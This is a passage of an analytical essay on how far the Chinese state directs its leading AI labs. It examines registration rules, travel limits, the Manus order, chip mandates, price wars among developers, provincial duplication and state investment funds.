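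Anthropic's Mythos model had a much larger effect than its paper. The Journal reports that Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match the model's skill at finding security flaws. In August Zhipu claimed to have done so, but the claim may be exaggerated, since independent comparisons still put Chinese models some months behind American ones at hacking. In September Chen cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking had entered a new stage, with AI attacking and defending on both sides.

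In this case, an American advance took only months to change what Beijing asked of its companies. Beijing wanted hacking ability, which has obvious uses in defence and attack, and it did not need to believe in AGI to ask for that. But the most capable general models have also been among the best at hacking. If Beijing keeps asking its companies to match each new American model, it could end up in a race to AGI without having decided to enter one.

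The American calls to slow down in September 2026 did not reassure Beijing either. The foreign ministry and the Global Times objected to them, and China Daily called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. China Daily also compared the companies' plan to a club whose founders write the rules before deciding who may join, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

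On 15 September, a day after the foreign ministry first objected, its spokesman Guo Jiakun was more receptive to the warnings themselves. He said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it [AI] from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), and that no single country or company could find the solution alone. The ministry's two responses are consistent if Beijing accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but refuses to let American companies decide how to respond. Chen's article, published the day after Amodei's essay, did not mention the calls, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

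The two governments were already preparing to talk. Kommersant's *Министр госбезопасности Китая заявил об опасностях ИИ для страны* notes that news of the first formal consultations on AI safety under Trump emerged in July, with a meeting planned for September. After Xi and Trump met in Washington, the American side announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that, by the American account, both sides had agreed to that term. According to Reuters, Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. The Express Tribune reported that Beijing's own statement on 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

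The difference in names is slight evidence that Beijing prefers not to make superintelligence the subject of its policy. Its willingness to talk is stronger evidence that it takes the risks seriously. But a government can discuss accidents with a rival while trying to overtake it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

### What secrecy can hide

Official documents cannot show what Xi privately believes about AGI. The Party writes its summaries of Politburo sessions for publication and leaves out disagreements and any contingency plans. The armed forces publish little about their most advanced research. Mao's government did not announce its atomic bomb before it was ready to test it.

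Public texts are more useful as evidence of what officials across the country have orders to do. A mobilization of the whole economy would involve thousands of people in ministries, provinces, banks and universities, and Beijing normally directs them through published plans and commentaries, as it has for chips and AI Plus. Silence about a third campaign on the same scale would be strange, especially since officials look to published priorities to win promotion. A secret programme inside one institute or a few companies would need no such publicity, and the documents provide almost no evidence of whether one exists.

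Official statements on AGI also go out of date. The planners wrote their cautious clause before Beijing's alarm over Mythos and before Tang announced Zhipu's project on self-improving AI. Chen's article came after both but repeated the 2025 wording. If the leaders have changed their minds since, the first sign may be how regulators treat Zhipu's project rather than a speech by Xi. Having just warned about self-improving AI, the regulators would have to decide whether to stop the project, leave it alone or help pay for it.

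## How far the Chinese state directs the leading labs

Chinese regulators could almost certainly stop Zhipu's project on self-improving AI. Americans who describe China's labs as state-controlled often have this kind of power in mind. But a government with that power may still let companies choose their own projects. A Chinese megaproject would need officials to tell the labs what to build, whose chips to use and when to finish.

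### Laws and political ties

Chinese companies have little legal protection against the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to help the intelligence services, and a company that refused could not expect a court to side with it against the Party. Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) accepts that Beijing can legally compel companies "to do its bidding", but argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. Intelligence officers could use the law to get a lab's user data or its help with a hacking operation, but it is poorly suited to directing research, because officials would first have to know what they wanted the lab to invent.

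Beijing usually steers private firms by milder means. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), describes several. The Party sets up its own organizations inside companies. State investors buy "golden shares", small stakes that can carry a board seat or a veto. Officials award titles such as "Little Giant" to promising firms. Local budgets tightened after about 2021, and since then Beijing has relied less on direct subsidies and more on mandates, which shift the cost to companies and other institutions.

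Chinese companies benefit from presenting their work as serving national priorities. A lab's patriotic statements are therefore weak evidence that it is following state orders, since a lab that chose its own research would have the same reason to make them.

The strongest official language is Xi's application of the whole-of-nation idea to AI and the phrase "extraordinary measures" in the 15th Five-Year Plan. DiPippo and colleagues, like Trivium, connect that phrase with core technologies such as integrated circuits. They also report that the planners want to curb wasteful local incentives and pool demand across the provinces, which would give Beijing more control over industry generally. But they conclude that Beijing intends to keep state-owned enterprises in heavy and security-sensitive industries and to delegate fast-moving ones, including AI, to private firms.

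### Permission to launch and to export

Since 2023, companies have had to register a generative AI model with regulators before offering it to the Chinese public. The pseudonymous Bit Wise notes in *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* that binding rules from July 2023 require a chatbot's output to represent "core socialist values". Registration typically takes two to five months, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*. Every leading lab has therefore had to censor its chatbot and wait for permission to launch it.

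Registration gives the state much less influence over what models can do. Developers rarely file again when they update a model, so DeepSeek has a single entry in the registry, covering both V3 and R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025. A government directing an AI race would probably track models more closely.

The state may soon have more say over exports. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*. The commerce ministry said most AI would remain exportable and open-source technology would get simpler licences. Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorizing their use overseas. The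 proposed controls exempt companies that only sell access to a model running on their own computers, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

If Beijing adopts the draft, a lab with restricted technology will need the state's permission to let foreigners download its model, a decision it used to make alone. The quick approvals suggest that officials do not want to use this power often, but the only evidence of those approvals is a state-linked account with an interest in reassuring foreign customers.

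### Travel limits

The state has also begun to restrict foreign travel by the people who build the models. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article ThePrint carried as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. The restrictions cover founders, researchers and executives whom officials choose for their importance to the country, so a junior engineer could be on the list while their manager is not. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies have asked top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek.

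Beijing has long restricted nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms in this way, but rarely private employees. The limits are among the best evidence that the government regards AI researchers as a national asset. However, Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, the industry ministry and the two companies did not respond to its questions, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many researchers the rules cover.

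A country would want travel limits like these if it were running a secret AGI project, much as General Groves wanted them at Los Alamos, but also if it were only afraid of losing its best engineers to American companies, so the limits don't show which is true of China. They may also backfire, since ambitious engineers now have a reason to leave China early in their careers, before officials consider them important.

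### The Manus order

Beijing's treatment of the start-up Manus is its most forceful use of power over an AI company so far. Manus makes an agent that browses the internet and writes reports for users. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for $2 billion.

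Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus almost immediately. In March 2026 they barred two of Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, and on 27 April the state planning agency's foreign investment review office cancelled the deal in a published order one line long, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta had several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from its systems, or face possible penalties. By then Meta had built the technology into its own products and some investors had been paid.

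Meta complied anyway. From the beginning of June it blocked Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale.

Beijing therefore made one of the world's largest companies undo its purchase of a firm that had already left China. Every Chinese founder who hopes to sell to an American buyer now has to consider that risk. But the order concerned who could own Manus, and there is no sign that officials told the company what to develop, before or afterwards. Manus was also not a frontier lab, since its agent ran largely on other companies' models. Beijing did not stop the company from moving to Singapore and dismissing its Chinese staff in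 2025. A government that closely directed its AI industry would probably have intervened then, when it would have been much easier.

### Domestic chips and military customers

The pressure to use Chinese chips comes closer to directing the labs' work, because it affects how they train their models. Yu writes that the state protects the market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers through procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance to state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia. Chan told Congress that Chinese labs "have been pushed" to work with Huawei and Cambricon on fitting models to domestic hardware. Nvidia supplied at least 90 per cent of China's AI chips before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent. American export controls caused part of that shift by keeping Nvidia's best products out.

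The labs have responded unevenly. When RAND looked in June 2025, developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. By late 2026 Zhipu and DeepSeek were building training systems with Huawei. Moonshot and Alibaba, however, still relied more heavily on foreign data centres full of Nvidia chips, as the consultant Paul Triolo explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). (VOA, the American government's broadcaster, writes "SI", for superintelligence, where most people write AI, so its headline is no evidence of what the labs are building.)

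Moonshot did not plan to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training until an American rule threatened its access to foreign data centres, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule seems to have done more than the Chinese government to move the lab towards domestic chips.

The push towards weaker domestic chips also fits badly with a race to AGI, as did Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200. RAND pointed out that a shortage of computing power forces Chinese companies to choose between better models soon and independence from foreign suppliers later, and the push favours independence.

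The army buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, which gives it some influence over the labs as a customer, but it has mostly bought what was already on sale. Beijing's pressure on companies to match the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos is better evidence of direction, and is the clearest known case of officials asking private labs for a particular capability. It is uncertain how much difference the pressure made. Zhipu says it has matched Mythos's hacking skill, but it was already trying to match the leading American models and could sell a tool that finds software flaws.

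### Who develops the registered models

Qian studied who builds AI in China by analysing more than 6,000 filings submitted up to November 2025 on two of the registration system's lists. One list covers generative AI models that companies have developed or adopted for a public service. The other covers algorithms that generate text, images, video and sound, and she used it mainly to see what the leading developers were focusing on.

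Private companies have dominated the development and use of registered models since 2023, and Qian saw no sign of this changing. State bodies had become more active but remained secondary. Among state-linked companies, the computer maker Inspur had seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Some state institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, built general models, but most built narrow ones. Engineers at Tongji University made "CivilGPT" for their own discipline, and state-controlled banks had registered seven customer-service assistants. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an earlier study of the same system, attributed about 22 per cent of registered tools to state-affiliated bodies, which is consistent with Qian's description.

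She also found that the leading developers were not all following the same plan. Only a minority, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, concentrated on general text models. Alibaba's filings leaned towards shopping and Tencent's towards entertainment, and all four of the largest technology companies offered "virtual humans", the artificial presenters used in live online sales.

Qian acknowledged limits to the data. The registry records families of models, not successive versions, so it misses much of the competition at the frontier. It covers only services for the Chinese public, which excludes military research, companies' internal systems and products sold abroad. Its dates run about three months late. She added that the lists were not perfectly clean.

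Subsidies for filing are a further problem with counting registered models. Dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) to register a model, and Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Five provinces account for more than 80 per cent of registered development and use, partly because rich local governments can pay more. Some entries probably exist because of the payments. A count of entries also gives a university's engineering chatbot the same weight as DeepSeek.

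Qian's study is strong evidence that state institutions don't build most Chinese AI. It is weaker evidence about whether the state directs AI companies, because a private company can follow government orders and still appear in the registry as private. Zhipu, for example, is a private developer with state-led funds among its shareholders. The study would also miss a secret military project. But it does show that thousands of developers were pursuing different products for different customers, which would be surprising if the whole industry were following a single plan.

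### What state support has achieved

RAND's *Full Stack*, an early assessment of Chinese AI policy, concluded that the state would probably speed up progress that private companies were already making. It expected the benefits to come from support for research, training, applications and cheaper computing, and forecast that China would remain "at least a close second" to the United States. Its conclusion about the state's effect is a judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody can observe how fast Alibaba or DeepSeek would have advanced without the policies.

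RAND called the state's allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient and some of its hardware spending wasteful. It also found the state-backed alternatives to software from Nvidia and other American companies too immature to replace it.

Later work reaches much the same conclusion with a different emphasis. DiPippo and colleagues describe a system that has become more centralized and more concerned with security. They are more worried that central control could suppress the local experiments that produced earlier successes, and that political goals could lead to bad investments. But they agree with *Full Stack* that private firms lead AI development, and Chan still sees a state more interested in using AI than in reaching AGI. DiPippo and Chan were both among the five people who wrote *Full Stack*, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement from independent researchers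 would be.

Chan told Congress that China was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make nearly all of its own semiconductors. Huawei had taken the lead in coordinating chip factories and equipment makers, and expected to produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, while Cambricon planned 500,000. He thought individual Chinese chips would stay well behind Nvidia's, and that the shortage of advanced factories would remain the main obstacle in the near term.

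By the end of 2026 that shortage was still holding the labs back. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release, and one source told Reuters it might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The source blamed American companies' defences against distillation and the new American limits on computing. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of Western ones. RAND's forecast of a close second place still looks reasonable, but it depends more on Huawei than it did in 2025.

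### Managed pluralism

Yu calls the Chinese arrangement "managed pluralism", in which the state sets the direction and the limits and many firms compete within them. The state also supports AI through infrastructure and education. Under the "East Data, West Computing" project, launched in 2022, China has built groups of data centres in provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, where land and electricity are cheap. Universities have shifted places and money towards computing and engineering, and schools now have to teach AI.

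Qian reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, calling China a hybrid in which local governments compete to attract developers. Lin gives the state less credit. He thinks state and market often conflict and that Beijing struggles to impose order on more than 5,000 AI companies. His view fits the labs' behaviour better, while Yu's better explains why the labs had engineers, electricity and customers.

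State control has also varied over time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era" of heavy investment and minimal regulation. The 2023 rules on chatbots were much stricter, though Bit Wise notes that regulators softened their first draft considerably before adopting it. The travel limits and the Manus order followed in 2026. Looking only at that year would wrongly suggest that Beijing had been tightening control all along.

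Managed pluralism can become impossible to disprove, since its supporters can count every independent act by a company as pluralism and every government order as management. Its most natural testable version predicts that Beijing will intervene over ownership, exports, political content and foreign suppliers, but will let companies choose their own research and compete for customers. The chip mandates and the request to match Mythos already weaken the case for this version, because they interfere with the research itself. An order that merged the leading labs or divided research tasks among them would refute it.

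The United States could also be described as a state that sets limits while companies compete. It restricts chip exports, reviews foreign takeovers and buys AI for its armed forces. The main difference is that China's limits reach further. The US government does not license chatbots based on their political views or bar founders from leaving the country while it reviews a sale.

### What a mobilized effort would look like

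A Chinese government that had mobilized its labs to build AGI would probably pool their computing power, merge them or divide the work among them, impose secrecy, and put one body in charge. There is some evidence of two of these steps and little of the others.

Beijing is building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool capacity across public and private data centres, and local governments give companies vouchers to spend on computing. These schemes spread access among many users, whereas an AGI project would concentrate it. The leading labs still have to find most of their computing power themselves. Moonshot rents what it uses for training and prefers foreign suppliers, and a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that capacity inside China could not fill the gap if it lost them. The company expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a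 year or more.

Moonshot's difficulty is a useful test, because a mobilized government would probably help one of its best labs by taking chips from less important users. Beijing has had little time to respond, since the American rule took effect only on 19 November 2026 and some foreign data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to keep serving Chinese customers. If officials move a large number of chips to Moonshot or Zhipu in 2027, that will be one of the clearest signs of mobilization so far.

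The labs have not merged. Zhipu and MiniMax are separate listed companies, and ByteDance and Tencent have offered researchers millions to leave rival labs. If officials wanted all these researchers on one project, they would not need to let companies compete to hire them.

Secrecy has increased, mainly through the travel limits and the proposed export controls. But the labs still publish detailed technical reports and the models themselves, and the state-linked account presented the October approvals as a sign that this would continue. The US government tried to keep even the existence of the Manhattan Project secret, whereas China's present rules look more like an attempt to keep certain people and techniques in the country.

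No single body appears to be in charge of the labs. The planning agency dealt with Manus, the commerce ministry handles exports, and the internet regulator supervises the registration of chatbots. The Party's science and technology commission could in principle coordinate them, but its work is largely secret, so this sign of state direction is the hardest to check. In semiconductors, Huawei visibly coordinates the work even though some of the research is secret, but no company or ministry is known to play that role for AI models.

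The powers Beijing already has would still help it mobilize later. Officials know who develops the main public models, have a list of researchers they consider important, and can block a company's sale to a foreign buyer. They could probably bring the leading labs under one command within months, but finding enough chips for them would take longer.

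## Price wars and duplicated effort among Chinese developers

Beijing would have to stop the leading labs from competing with each other before it could bring them under one command. Chinese developers sell their models for very little, hire away each other's researchers, and take money from provinces that compete to host them. Chinese commentators call this *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition so intense that it destroys the competitors' profits without a matching gain.

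David Lin, a former CIA analyst now at a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, centred his June 2026 case against the picture of a state-directed AI industry on involution. Lin accepts that Beijing's policies helped cause the competition but argues that Beijing cannot fully control it.

### The price cuts of May 2024

Developers charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Prices were already falling in 2023, which KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* attributes to more efficient methods and larger scale. They fell much faster in May 2024.

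On 15 May 2024 ByteDance launched its Doubao models and charged 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per million tokens for the main business version. OpenAI's new GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens, according to TechNode (2024). Six days later Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, just below Doubao. Four hours later Baidu made two of its models free. Tencent cut its prices too.

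Lin writes that ByteDance "slashed" Doubao's price by 99 per cent. According to the report he links to, Lv (2024), *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector*, Doubao was a new product, and the 99.3 per cent figure was ByteDance's own marketing comparison with the industry average. Baidu made only its lighter models free, as Le (2024) points out in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*. Alibaba did cut the price of an existing model, so Lin is right that a price war broke out.

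Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business, gave an ordinary commercial reason for charging so little, saying that heavy use greatly reduces the cost of answering each request. A data centre costs nearly as much when its chips are idle as when they are busy, and a busy one can process many customers' requests together. A low price can therefore pay for itself if it attracts enough customers. That December ByteDance also set a low price, 3 yuan per million tokens, for a model that interprets images. The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024) put this at 85 per cent below the industry average.

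### DeepSeek's cut and what followed

When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash. It blamed a shortage of high-end computing power and expected V4-Pro's price to fall once Huawei's new Ascend 950 machines arrived in large numbers in the second half of the year, according to Republic World's *China’s DeepSeek To Make Permanent 75% Price Cut*.

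DeepSeek offered a 75 per cent discount on its V4-Pro model until 31 May, and made the lower price permanent about a week before that date. The price per million tokens fell from $1.74 to $0.435 for input (the text a customer sends) and from $3.48 to $0.87 for output (the text the model writes), according to The Tech Portal's *China’s DeepSeek permanently cuts prices of flagship V4-Pro AI model by 75%* (2026). The Tech Portal thinks the growing supply of Huawei chips probably explains the decision, but DeepSeek did not give that reason.

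Other companies cut prices within weeks. AI Weekly's *Five Chinese AI Labs Cut Token Prices Up to 99%* lists ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax, Alibaba and Xiaomi, but it gives few details and the cuts are hard to compare. Alibaba's 50 per cent cut was a discount for the June shopping festival, and ByteDance's applied to a cheaper version of its video model. MiniMax, however, halved the price of its M3 series, and Xiaomi cut the price of one model by 99 per cent.

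DeepSeek may not have kept its own price down. *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher* (Sunil, 2026) compares V4-Pro's prices at its official release on 13 August with those of V4-Flash. A 75 per cent cut to V4-Pro alone would have reduced the original ratio of 12 to about 3. Unless the ratios of 12 and 14 refer to different kinds of token, either V4-Flash had become far cheaper by August or DeepSeek had reversed the cut. A reversal would make sense for a company short of chips, because low prices attract more requests than it can serve.

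### What a 75 per cent cut does to profit

Suppose a customer sends V4-Pro 2 billion tokens a month and receives 1 billion. At the original prices the bill is $6,960, half for input and half for output. After the cut it is $1,740, so DeepSeek needs four times as much business to bring in the same revenue.

Restoring the profit takes more, because every extra request uses chips and electricity. The table shows three invented figures for the cost of serving this customer. Gross profit here is the customer's bill minus that cost, before subtracting salaries and the expense of training the next model.

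| Monthly cost of serving the customer | Gross profit before the cut | Gross profit after the cut | Growth in use needed to restore the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $6,460 | $1,240 | About 5 times |
| $1,500 | $5,460 | $240 | About 23 times |
| $2,000 | $4,960 | −$260 | No amount is enough |

In the last row, each new customer adds to the loss, so the company can recover only by making its model cheaper to run, which is why Tan's point about unit costs matters. If heavier use reduced the cost in the middle row from $1,500 to $750, DeepSeek would need about five and a half times the original business instead of 23 times.

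The large platforms can afford to wait for costs to fall, and customers who come for cheap AI may also pay them for storage and computing. A start-up that sells only AI has to find investors to cover its losses. Zhipu's revenue is too small to fund its project on self-improving AI, and Semafor reports that the company plans to fund its AGI work with the proceeds of a domestic share listing. Semafor also reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of all its departments to pursue AGI. The price war has therefore made these founders more dependent on investors, but it has not made them give up on AGI.

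### Why critics see a lack of coordination

A government determined to reach AGI first would have good reason to prevent a price war. Price cuts leave developers with less money for research, and chips that serve low-priced requests are not available to train better models. In a coordinated programme the state would also decide who got the best chips. The Tech Portal reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were racing to secure Huawei's chips after the V4 launch, which suggests that at least some of the supply is allocated first come, first served.

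The price war is evidence against a Chinese AGI megaproject, but it is weaker evidence against other kinds of state direction. The AI Plus initiative's targets concern the use of AI by businesses and households, which cheap models encourage. Officials who care more about adoption than about AGI could be content with a price war even if it ruins developers' profits.

### Too many models, and too few researchers

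China had more than 200 large language models by May 2024, according to a state-media count that Fortune (2024) repeated. Both that count and the total of more than 5,000 AI companies exaggerate the duplication, because most of these companies do not train models that compete with DeepSeek's. *China's AI Hype Echoes Mao's 'Satellite' Era*, an opinion article in The Daily Economy, suggests that many of the companies do not develop AI at all, and says that some Chinese solar-panel makers had produced shoes until subsidies arrived. The more serious duplication is among the ten or so developers with large budgets, several of which train similar general models on scarce chips.

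Chinese AI developers also compete for the same people. Lin points out that the leading companies all lie within a two-hour flight of one another, which makes it easy to change employers. He concedes that a competitive job market is not bad in itself, but he objects to companies poaching senior researchers when they could train new ones. However, researchers who change jobs take methods with them, so a technique one lab discovers soon reaches the others. Poaching may therefore make up for some of the waste of having separate labs.

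### Provinces with their own champions

Lin's third form of involution is competition between provincial governments, which he says finance rival companies to claim credit for the next DeepSeek. Some have invested in companies based in other provinces. Much of the academic support for his view comes from *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, a 2024 study by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh of 580 provincial AI documents issued between 2017 and 2022.

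Khanal and colleagues compared the State Council's 2017 AI plan with the provincial plans that followed. The State Council's plan mentioned international competition or competitiveness 14 times and national security eight times, while all the provincial plans together mentioned them 11 and four times. Beijing, Shanghai and Jiangsu, three of the strongest places for AI, mentioned neither. Provinces did refer to defence more often than the State Council, but mostly those with large military industries that had products to sell, such as Shaanxi and Sichuan.

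The provinces also did not divide the national goal between them. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) by 2020. Only about half of the provinces set numerical targets, but these added up to 432 billion yuan, almost the same total Nesta had found earlier. The city of Beijing aimed for about 112 billion and Shanghai for 100 billion. Under a common plan, the provincial targets would have added up to something near the national figure. For 2025 they came to 704 billion yuan, about 1.8 times the national target of 400 billion, down from 2.9 times for 2020.

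Officials could set high targets without spending money, so the excess is better evidence of what they wanted their superiors to read than of how much money they wasted. MacroPolo describes the 2017 plan as a signal to mayors, university presidents and other local officials that they would be rewarded for promoting AI. On that account, officials set high targets to win Beijing's approval, as Beijing had encouraged them to do.

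Lin's main example is Anhui, an eastern province whose capital, Hefei, is home to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. He writes that, according to Anhui's plan, regional competition drives the province's AI investments, rather than national security or Beijing's directives. Khanal and colleagues make a milder claim, that Anhui's officials cited regional competition as "a main reason" for having a plan, since other provinces had already published theirs. Xinhua's *E China Anhui releases a new-generation AI industry plan* (2018) reported the release that June, while Khanal and colleagues date the plan to 2020. On either date, the plan predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show what has driven Anhui's investments since then.

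Lin also claims that more than 30 provincial governments, nearly all of those in China, are each backing their own preferred companies. The American Affairs article he cites does describe cities outbidding each other. They typically pay 30 to 60 per cent of a company's computing bill, usually up to a limit of $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. But the article also says that poorer inland provinces such as Guizhou supply land, electricity and data centres instead of trying to produce a DeepSeek. Khanal and colleagues counted seven provinces and regions with no dedicated AI plan by May 2023. Of the provinces planning for 2026 to 2030, nine support general-purpose large models alongside models for local industries, which is still a great deal of duplication but involves far fewer than 30 provinces.

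### Did the provinces lead Beijing?

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, goes further than Lin and argues that the provinces acted first. Fourteen of them published 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council announced its own. After 2017 some of them relabeled old plans to qualify for central support. Zeng thinks the local officials were competing for money and had little awareness of geopolitics, although to foreigners it looked like a whole nation answering Beijing's call.

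The timing is less decisive than it seems, because some of the 20 provincial plans may have followed an earlier signal from Beijing. In 2015 the State Council's Internet Plus plan had already named AI as one of 11 sectors to develop. One of Zeng's examples, Guangdong's plan of February 2016, was for "intelligent manufacturing", which covers much more than AI. His argument is stronger for the few provinces whose plans date from 2009 to 2012.

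Cheng (2025) found evidence for a middle position. Local governments used financial support more than orders to align AI companies with the central government's objectives, so the same grant can serve both a province's own growth and national policy. American Affairs describes a system in which Beijing sets priorities and local officials win promotion by delivering visible results. Duplication is partly how this system works, since Beijing can watch several provinces try something and copy whatever succeeds.

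### Beijing's campaign against involution

By 2025 China's leaders thought the method had gone too far. On 1 July a Party economic commission that Xi chairs promised to curb disorderly price competition and close outdated factories. The same month, in a speech quoted in American Affairs, Xi complained that officials everywhere were choosing AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" A revised competition law that took effect that October bars online platforms from forcing sellers to price goods below cost.

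Xi's question is hard to reconcile with the idea that he has mobilized the country to build AGI, since a leader who wanted every province working on AI would not scold them for doing so. But he could also have asked it because he wanted a single national effort and objected to officials spreading money across dozens of local ones.

The campaign has not ended the price war in AI. DeepSeek made its cut permanent ten months after Xi's speech, and MiniMax and Xiaomi followed with cuts of their own. The new competition law would not have stopped them, because it protects merchants on shopping platforms and these companies were discounting their own products. Beijing also has less reason to intervene in AI than in solar panels or cars. Those industries built more factories than they could use, whereas AI developers are short of chips and their low prices help the government meet its adoption targets.

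Beijing has not merged the developers either. Lin reports that the price cuts have ruined mid-sized firms, but that consolidation came from market competition, and the survivors are the companies that could bear losses longest. He also warns that clumsy American sanctions could do Beijing's "consolidation work for it". A private company that Washington treats as an arm of the Party loses foreign customers and investors, and has more reason to turn to the state.

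### What solar panels and electric cars suggest

Solar panels and electric cars are the best-known Chinese industries to go through involution. In both, provinces supported far more manufacturers than the market needed, and the manufacturers undercut each other for years. Many went bankrupt, and even the strongest have had years of heavy losses. China nevertheless makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and leads the world in electric cars.

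Thorbecke, a newspaper columnist, expects a similar result in AI and calls the domestic contest a "survival-of-the-fittest fight club". She thinks it has created more momentum than industrial policy has. According to Harvard Kennedy School, researchers who studied the robot maker UBTECH see the same rivalry starting in humanoid robots and expect price competition to be one of China's advantages if the technical problems are solved.

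These cases count against inferring from the price wars that China will fall behind. An observer in 2010 who saw hundreds of Chinese solar companies selling at a loss could have concluded, mostly correctly, that nobody was in charge, but would have been wrong to conclude that China would lose the industry.

The comparison is weaker for AGI. A solar company can compete with a modest factory, and its rivals' factories do not make its own panels worse. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, so dividing a limited supply among many owners makes it harder for any of them to train one. American Affairs estimates, for example, that the more than 50 data centres in Guizhou have AI computing power equal to roughly 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about a quarter of what xAI has at a single site in Memphis. Lin also argues that price wars teach companies to run models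 cheaply and discourage the long, uncertain research that leads to breakthroughs. Involution may therefore give China excellent inexpensive models without bringing it closer to superintelligence.

### Could Beijing end the rivalry?

Neither duplicated effort nor waste rules out state mobilization. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. The Daily Economy's article compares China's AI boom to the Great Leap Forward of the late 1950s, when local officials falsely reported enormous harvests to please Mao and millions starved. The comparison is overdrawn, but that campaign mobilized the whole country and was catastrophically wasteful.

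The price war is better evidence than the duplicated effort, because the teams on the Manhattan Project had one customer and did not need to compete for business. It shows that nobody is coordinating the Chinese labs' commercial decisions today, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Beijing could start coordinating them.

Zeng thought in 2020 that foreigners vastly exaggerated Beijing's power to steer domestic companies and capital towards a single goal. His evidence predates the stricter controls of the past few years, including the travel limits and the Manus order. Beijing has also coordinated the provinces when it wanted to, most clearly by assigning western provinces to host data centres for the coast. But that plan benefited poor provinces, while merging the AI labs would hurt rich ones, where city governments own stakes in the companies and collect taxes from them, and local officials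 have built careers on them. Xi could overrule these officials, as Chinese leaders have before, but he would have to want a single AGI project more than the growth and cheap AI that their rivalry produces.

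## Chinese state funds and American private spending

Xi would also have to find the money for a single AGI project. People who think China has already mobilized often point to large sums of public money, while their critics point to the much larger sums American companies spend. Both sides' figures can be accurate because they measure different things.

### State funds, loans and vouchers

The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which started in January 2025, is the Chinese state fund aimed most directly at AI. RAND describes it as an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups. It buys shares in companies, so the state hopes to get its money back. Its capital is only slightly more than Alibaba spent on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026.

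The National Integrated Circuit Investment Fund, which backs chipmakers, is much larger. It raised 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) for its third phase in 2024, after about 340 billion yuan in the first two. It invests in chips of every kind, including those for phones and cars. The chip fund also invests in the AI fund, so adding the two counts some of the money twice.

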